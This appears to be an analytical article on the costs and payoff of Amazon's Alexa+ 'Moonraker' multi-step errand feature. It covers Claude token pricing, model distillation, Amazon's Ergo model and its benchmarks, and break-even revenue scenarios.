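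From 2027 Amazon will pay for Anthropic's models by the token instead of by the hour of computing, according to a report by The Information that The Decoder's *Amazon engineers are reportedly distilling Anthropic models to cut costs* summarises. This change affects all these measures and could raise Amazon's costs sharply. An Amazon spokesperson denied that the expanded partnership would raise its costs, and Anthropic pointed to lower prices relative to what its models can do.

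Under the existing terms, much of the cost of using Claude could appear in the budget as processor time, which may explain why the Moonraker document gave a figure for "GPU costs" but not for Claude.

Either side could be right about the effect, because it depends on how busy the hardware is. Suppose a server with eight GPUs costs $24 an hour. The example request in the previous section costs 7.6 cents at the list price of Claude Sonnet 5, so paying for the server is cheaper than paying by the token only if it handles more than about 316 such requests an hour. Amazon's real terms are private, and an hourly price for Claude probably includes a fee for the model as well as the hardware.

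On this reasoning, token pricing would add the most cost to Alexa's everyday traffic, because a constant flow of requests keeps processors busy. It might save money on a new feature like Moonraker, since Amazon would not have to pay for idle processors while waiting for people to try it.

Token pricing would also change how Amazon could save money. Fitting 50% more requests onto each server saves Amazon money when it pays by the hour, but if it paid by the token, those savings would go to Anthropic until Anthropic lowered its prices. Amazon could then save only by sending Claude fewer requests, shortening prompts and answers, or caching more of the text.

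The Next Web's *Amazon seeks cheaper AI alternatives as Anthropic shifts to token-based pricing* (2026) names three Amazon products that rely on Claude: the coding agent Kiro, the workplace assistant Quick, and Alexa for Shopping. Alexa for Shopping is the shopping assistant in the Amazon app, so the report doesn't directly show how much Alexa+ on an Echo still used Claude by June 2026.

Some Amazon engineers have reportedly responded with distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. For example, they might give Claude a million household requests, record the tool calls it makes, and train a small model to make the same calls. Running Claude on those requests would cost $76,000 at 7.6 cents each, which Amazon could recover quickly if the small model then handled millions of requests a day.

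A distilled model works best on requests that resemble its examples, and it learns the larger model's mistakes along with its skills. For linked requests, the examples would have to include fully booked restaurants, cancelled rides and contacts with the same name. A model trained only on successful bookings might not handle a failed one correctly.

The Decoder reports that Amazon has certain rights to use Anthropic's models in this way. Amazon's cloud customers can't do the same, because Bedrock's distillation service supports Nova and Meta's Llama models but not Claude. The smaller models are for internal use, and the report doesn't connect them with Alexa.

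Amazon is also one of Anthropic's largest investors, with up to $33 billion committed, so it benefits somewhat from Anthropic's success. But that doesn't help the Alexa team, which has to keep to its own budget.

### Could Amazon's own models run Moonraker?

In mid-2026, Amazon's models did not look like an obvious replacement for Claude. Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's work on AI models and chips, said in June that they "haven't been at the very frontier for the very largest, most demanding workloads" (Stan, 2026, *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*). He hoped Amazon would be among the leaders within a year.

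His remark doesn't rule Nova out for Moonraker. Booking a ride and sending a text is a small job compared with the work companies now give the largest models. But it requires consistency, and Amazon's evidence of that was thin. In December 2025 Amazon (2025) announced that Nova Act, its agent for using websites, had reached 90% reliability on early customers' tasks. At that rate, an errand that needed two such tasks would succeed 81% of the time. The customers had also chosen and prepared those tasks in advance, whereas a household might ask for anything.

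*Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported at the end of July that Amazon was retiring most of its main Nova models to concentrate on a single new one. Two of the models it names, Reel and Canvas, produce video and images, so losing them should make little difference to Alexa's ability to carry out multi-step tasks. Premier, the largest of the original Nova models, would have been a more natural candidate for Moonraker. The change came only months after the documents about moving Alexa+ from Claude to Amazon's models, so Alexa's engineers may have had to find substitutes for some of the models meant to replace Claude.

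#### OpenAI as an alternative

Early in 2026, *Amazon Discusses Getting Special Access to OpenAI Tech* (Gardizy, Perloff and Efrati) reported that Amazon had also been discussing an agreement under which OpenAI's researchers and engineers might customise models for Amazon's products. One of the article's sources gave Alexa as an example. Fortune (2026) linked the talks to Amazon's plan to invest tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI.

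The companies did reach an agreement. OpenAI says they will develop customised models for Amazon's "customer-facing applications", and that Amazon's teams will be able to adapt the models for products and agents. Those applications could easily include Alexa, but there is no public sign that Alexa+ has started using an OpenAI model.

OpenAI would bring useful experience, since its GPT-Live-1 has one of the best published scores on spoken tasks. It has also committed to using Amazon's Trainium chips, so Amazon might be able to run a customised model on them. But Amazon would still be paying another company for the most important part of its assistant. The main financial benefit may be a stronger bargaining position with Anthropic, which has more reason to offer a good price if Amazon can go elsewhere.

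#### Ergo

The single new model that Amazon had been working on appears to be Ergo, which it released on 1 December 2026. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only 55 billion of them at a time, according to *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (Gillin, 2026). Each token therefore needs about as much calculation as it would in a model a twentieth of the size. The chips still have to hold all 1.1 trillion parameters in memory, so Ergo is economical only when many requests share those chips, and Alexa receives plenty of requests.

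DeSantis called Ergo "not quite as good" as the latest closed models but better than the best of a few months earlier. Amazon (2026) published scores that mostly support him. On AutomationBench-AA, a test of professional work with an independent public leaderboard, Ergo scored 70.0, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 69.5, and the older Opus 4.8 scored 45.6. On Amazon's own software-engineering tasks, Ergo scored 65.4 and Opus 5.5 scored 85.3.

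These scores suggest that Ergo is more capable than whichever Sonnet model Amazon used for the Moonraker tests. Ergo beat Opus 4.8 on both tests, and Opus 4.8 is newer than any Claude model available in late 2025 and belongs to a more powerful line than Sonnet. The need for strong reasoning, which was the best argument for using Claude in the Moonraker tests, therefore no longer rules out an Amazon model.

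The next table compares Ergo with three Claude models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the test of multi-step computer work from the previous section. The costs are for the same example request of four model calls, at list prices and without caching.

| Model | Input and output price per million tokens | Cost of the example request | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 and $20 | 15.2 cents | 65.2% |
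| Claude Sonnet 5 | $2 and $10 | 7.6 cents | 10.3% |
| Amazon Ergo | $1 and $3 | 3.6 cents | 46.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 and $0.50 | 0.38 cents | 39.2% |

Ergo costs less than half as much as Sonnet 5 and does far better on this test. But Haiku 5.5 comes within seven points of Ergo at about a ninth of the cost, so moving from Claude to an Amazon model doesn't automatically save money. Amazon has to pay Anthropic's price for Haiku but can run Ergo at cost, so Ergo could still be cheaper for Amazon if its running cost is far enough below its list price. Amazon hasn't published that running cost.

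Speed may be Ergo's bigger advantage. Ergo writes more than 400 tokens a second on Trainium3, and 2,200 on a new system that adds a second processor for producing output. Alexa's engineers found written reasoning too slow, but Ergo could write 300 tokens of it in 0.75 seconds at the lower speed and 0.14 seconds at the higher one. A spoken assistant could then reason about a difficult request without an awkward silence, although Amazon would still have to pay for the extra tokens and the faster hardware.

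Amazon designed Ergo for software development and office work, and announced it as a model for businesses. The scores above don't cover noisy speech, family contacts or a ride company that stops responding. They also don't measure how often Ergo completes the same errand many times in a row, which Moonraker would need most. Amazon could train Ergo further on Alexa requests, as it did with its suppliers' models, but Ergo was released on 1 December, too recently for public use to show whether that works.

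### Testing on Claude while moving away from it

In late 2025, Amazon was testing Moonraker on a Claude model, and at about the same time it was trying to move Alexa+ away from Claude to save money.

The two plans can fit together. Engineers often use the strongest model they can get to find out whether a task is possible, then look for a cheaper one once it works. Amazon built Alexa+ so that its engineers could swap models. Amazon could also have been moving requests for timers and light switches off Claude to keep it for the requests that needed it. In either case, testing Moonraker on Claude would make sense.

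Changing the model later would still take effort. Engineers adjust prompts and tools to suit a particular model, and another model may make different mistakes with them. A new model might text Sam as asked but misread the ride company's arrival time. Because the assistant would spend money, Amazon would have to repeat much of its testing, including tests for rare failures that take many attempts to find.

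The planners may already have assumed a cheaper model when they projected $100 million. If so, the cost has less room to fall, and the Claude tests are weaker evidence of how well the finished product would work.

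## Would a more capable Alexa earn back its cost?

Most Americans who use Alexa+ pay nothing extra for it, so Amazon has to make its money from what they do with the assistant. If Moonraker cost $100 million a year and Amazon kept 5% of each sale as profit, the project would have to bring in $2 billion a year of purchases that customers would not otherwise have made to break even. That is a small sum for Amazon, but the company's published figures don't show how many extra purchases Alexa+ causes. The best-known Moonraker example, booking a ride and texting a friend, doesn't involve Amazon's shop.

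### How Alexa could make money

Amazon at first sold Echo speakers cheaply, hoping owners would spend more on its other products. That strategy failed, and when it became clear that Alexa+ could not be profitable on its own, Amazon tied it to Prime, according to *Amazon launches premium Alexa tablets to take on Apple and Samsung* (Herrera, 2026). The table shows what it would take for each source of income to bring in $100 million a year.

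| Source of income | What would bring in $100 million |
|---|---|
| Shopping | $2 billion of extra purchases at a 5% margin |
| Prime | 720,000 members who would otherwise have left, at $139 a year |
| Separate subscriptions | 420,000 subscribers at $240 a year |
| Devices | 10 million extra devices at $10 profit each |
| Advertising | A 0.13% rise in Amazon's advertising sales |
| Partner fees | 200 million bookings at 50 cents each |

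The margin, the profit per device and the booking fee are assumptions. The rows for Prime, subscriptions and advertising count income before costs, such as free deliveries and video for Prime members, so Amazon would need more than the table shows.

Separate subscriptions look like the weakest source of revenue, since Prime costs less and includes Alexa+. Amazon has not said how many people subscribe, according to Herrera. Devices may bring in more than they used to, because Amazon has begun selling more expensive ones, including a $499.99 Alexa tablet, though one of the tablet's main purposes is still to get people to use Alexa+.

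Advertising would need the smallest change, because Alexa+ already carries ads. If someone with an Echo Show asks to see mirrorless cameras, a sponsored camera can appear among the results, and the customer can ask about it or add it to the cart. Companies that already buy sponsored listings from Amazon have their ads included automatically, according to Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026). Amazon's advertising sales were $19.64 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026).

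An assistant that completes errands by itself leaves less room for advertising. A search page can show a dozen products, several of them sponsored, while a spoken assistant might suggest one or two. If the user has approved routine purchases in advance, there may be no chance to show an ad. Amazon could let companies pay to be the assistant's first choice, but users would then have reason to distrust its choices.

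### Losses before Alexa+

Amazon's record of earning money indirectly from devices is poor. The division that makes them lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by GeekWire. That is about $5 billion a year, similar to the annual figure Fortune (2022) cited. These losses predate Alexa+ and cover the whole division, not just Alexa.

Amazon justified some of this spending with a measure called "downstream impact", which credited a product with what its owners spent elsewhere at Amazon. But people who buy an Echo may already be keen Amazon customers, so if an Echo owner spends $500 a year more than someone without one, the speaker might have caused all of that difference or none of it. Amazon told GeekWire that it judges its businesses in several ways and that the devices organisation had created many profitable ones.

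People also used the old Alexa for things that earned Amazon little. In 2018 it handled about a billion interactions a week, mostly simple requests for music or the weather, according to Popular Science's *Alexa, why are you losing so much money?*. Partnerships that let people order a Domino's pizza or an Uber by voice never became popular. The Information reported that year that only 2% of people with Alexa devices had bought anything by voice, a figure Amazon disputed.

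The failure of those partnerships is a warning for Moonraker, but ordering through the old Alexa was also clumsy because it relied on skills and set phrases. Some users may have wanted to order by voice but found a phone easier.

### Has Alexa+ changed what people do?

Amazon says a more capable Alexa has earned back its cost. Andy Jassy wrote in his 2026 letter to shareholders that customers were talking to Alexa twice as much as before, "completing purchases on devices three times more", streaming 25% more music and using smart-home functions 50% more. In October, Amazon said customers were talking to Alexa two to three times more.

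These figures don't include how much households bought through their Echos before the increase. Suppose a household used to buy one $20 item a year. Tripling its purchases would add $40 a year in sales, or $2 of profit at a 5% margin. If it used to buy one item every five years, tripling its purchases would add only $8 a year in sales.

They also lack a comparison group. Many of the first people to use Alexa+ had asked for early access, so they were probably keener on Alexa than most owners, and people often use a new product more in the first few months. A fair test would randomly assign some customers to Alexa+ and others to the old version, then compare the two groups. Amazon could have run such a test during the long early-access period, but Jassy doesn't mention one in his letter.

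Even a real increase in orders through Alexa could add nothing to Amazon's sales. Someone who asks an Echo to reorder dog food might otherwise have ordered it from Amazon's app that evening. To know what Alexa+ is worth, Amazon has to measure each customer's total spending, not just the orders placed through Alexa.

Amazon's user numbers are hard to interpret too. In October it said that "hundreds of millions" of customers were using "the new Alexa experiences". That phrase could include Alexa for Shopping, which needs neither an Echo nor Prime, so the number of people who talk to Alexa+ may be smaller. Jassy wrote in his letter that Alexa has 600 million active "endpoints", but these include cars, offices, Fire TV and Prime Video. A family with three Echos and a Fire TV could count as four endpoints.

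### A break-even example

Suppose Moonraker costs $100 million a year and has 50 million active users, which works out to $2 per user. If Amazon makes 5 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, each user has to spend $40 more a year for Amazon to break even ($2 ÷ 0.05).

Both the number of users and the margin are assumptions. The table shows the extra purchases each user would have to make under others.

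| Active users | 3% margin | 5% margin | 10% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $333 | $200 | $100 |
| 25 million | $133 | $80 | $40 |
| 50 million | $67 | $40 | $20 |
| 100 million | $33 | $20 | $10 |

A margin of 5% is reasonable for Amazon's shops. In the third quarter of 2026, operating profit was about 7.7% of sales in its North American business and 3.7% in its international one, based on Amazon (2026). Those businesses include advertising, which is probably more profitable than selling goods, so the margin on goods alone may be lower. But an extra order might have a higher margin than the average because Amazon has already paid for the warehouse and the website.

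Amazon's claims for Rufus, the shopping assistant it replaced in May, make $40 seem achievable. Modern Retail's *Why Amazon discontinued its AI-powered Rufus chatbot for Alexa shopping agent* reports that, according to Amazon, Rufus had 300 million users in 2025 and helped bring in nearly $12 billion a year of additional sales, or just under $40 per user. But Rufus answered questions from people who were already looking at products, while many of Moonraker's users would be arranging a ride or a dinner. The $12 billion also depends on Amazon's estimate of what Rufus users would have bought without it.

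The table treats the cost as fixed, but heavy use would raise it. At the Claude Sonnet prices of late 2025, the earlier example request cost 11.4 cents, so it would have to lead to an average of $2.28 in extra purchases to cover its cost. If only one request in 20 led to an extra purchase, that purchase would have to be about $46. With Haiku 5.5, the average needed falls to about 8 cents in extra purchases per request.

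Besides paying for GPUs, Amazon has to pay engineers, answer complaints and perhaps refund people for mistaken bookings. If those other costs matched the GPU bill, every figure in the table would double.

### Why Amazon replaced Rufus

In May 2026, Amazon merged Rufus into Alexa, putting the assistant where its customers already shop. Customers had to click an icon to use Rufus. Alexa for Shopping instead answers suitable questions in the main search bar by default, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026).

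Juozas Kaziukėnas, an e-commerce analyst, told Modern Retail that Amazon had two assistants that seemed to do similar things, and that Alexa was the stronger brand. Amazon had already been testing or releasing many of Alexa for Shopping's features under the Rufus name.

The merger also lets Amazon use what people say at home to sell them things later. Someone could discuss a child's science project with an Echo, then ask the Amazon app for supplies without explaining the project again, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026). A conversation that earns nothing at the time might therefore lead to a sale the next day. This is the best argument that errands such as Moonraker's could pay for themselves through shopping. For example, an assistant that has booked a camping trip could suggest a tent.

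Amazon seems to expect most of Alexa's return to come from its shop and the advertisements there. The company doesn't limit Alexa for Shopping to Prime members, and most of its advertising income comes from sponsored listings in search results. Jassy has said AI assistants create several opportunities to show customers relevant products, some of them sponsored.

By late October, more than 400 million customers had used Alexa for Shopping in the previous 12 months, according to *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse* (Constantin, 2026). The name was less than six months old, so the total presumably includes people who used Rufus. Jassy also said that US customers who use the assistant spend 50% more per order than those who don't. The assistant may not cause the difference, because people are more likely to ask for advice about a $600 laptop than about a $6 pack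 of batteries, so their orders would be larger anyway.

### How Alexa compares with its rivals

The Next Web compared Moonraker with agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which can browse the web and are less tied to one shop. Alexa+ depends more on companies that have agreed to connect to it. OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 also does well on spoken tests, but none of them included Alexa+.

Apple and Google have another advantage because they make the software on most phones. A phone already holds its owner's contacts, messages and ride apps, so it is a natural place to book a car and text a friend, whereas an Echo may need a paired phone to send the text. But an Echo is easier to use when someone is cooking or has left their phone upstairs.

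So far, being able to act for users has not guaranteed sales. In 2026, OpenAI ended Instant Checkout, a feature that let people buy products inside ChatGPT. Several retailers, including Etsy, said people weren't buying much that way, according to The Daily Upside's *Amazon Retires Shopping Chatbot Rufus, Handing Role to Alexa Instead*. Amazon's Buy for Me drew complaints from retailers, who said that they had never agreed to take part and that it let customers order products that were sold out or didn't exist. Amazon replied that the feature helps businesses reach new customers.

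Meta says shopping is already the top use of its agent, Muse. Amazon blocked Muse from its site in September 2026. Jassy told analysts the next month that few customers were shopping through outside agents yet because the experience was "still not great". He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the end of Instant Checkout supports his claim. He expects Alexa for Shopping to become the main agent people use to buy from Amazon, partly because it already has their past purchases, addresses and payment details.

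Amazon can block outside agents from its store, but it can't stop people from asking ChatGPT or their phone to book a table. If they get used to using another assistant for errands, they may also start asking it what to buy. Some of Moonraker's value could therefore come from keeping sales Amazon would otherwise lose, which would be hard to measure because it wouldn't appear as growth.

### Should Amazon go ahead or wait?

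The best case for going ahead is that people form habits early and Amazon can afford the risk. $100 million is about 0.4% of Amazon's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026. Real customers would also reveal problems that internal tests miss, such as ambiguous names and restaurants that never confirm. Jassy makes a similar general argument in his letter, where he says he would rather invest a little too much in an important change than spend too little and miss most of the benefit.

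The financial case for waiting is strong because models are quickly getting cheaper. If Moonraker's cost fell 13-fold in a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for AI in general, 50 million users would each have to buy only about $3 more a year to cover it, instead of $40.

How much Amazon would gain by waiting for GPU costs to fall depends on how much more people would buy. Suppose each of the 50 million users bought $10 more a year, and Amazon made $25 million in profit on those sales before GPU costs. If the GPUs cost $100 million, it would lose $75 million in the first year. If it waited until they cost about $8 million, it would make $17 million a year. But if each user bought $80 more, Amazon would make $100 million in the first year, which it would give up by waiting.

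Amazon could also rent the GPUs to cloud customers and be paid immediately. Its cloud division increased sales by 39% in the year to the third quarter and kept about 39 cents of each dollar of sales as operating profit. Jassy wrote in his letter that the division could grow faster with more capacity. Amazon also has less cash to spare than you would expect from its profits. In the 12 months to September, it paid out $42.4 billion more than it took in, including its spending on equipment and buildings.

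An early release could also put people off. Someone whose ride never arrives may not try the feature again, even after Amazon fixes it. In July, many of the services that would make linked requests useful were still only planning to connect to Alexa+, so the first users would have had fewer tasks to give it.

Before deciding on a full release, Amazon could give Moonraker to five million randomly chosen users and compare their total spending, and how many of them keep Prime, with those of five million others. At $2 per user, the trial would cost about $10 million, plus any fixed costs. It would also measure how much customers spend because of the assistant, which Jassy's figures leave out.
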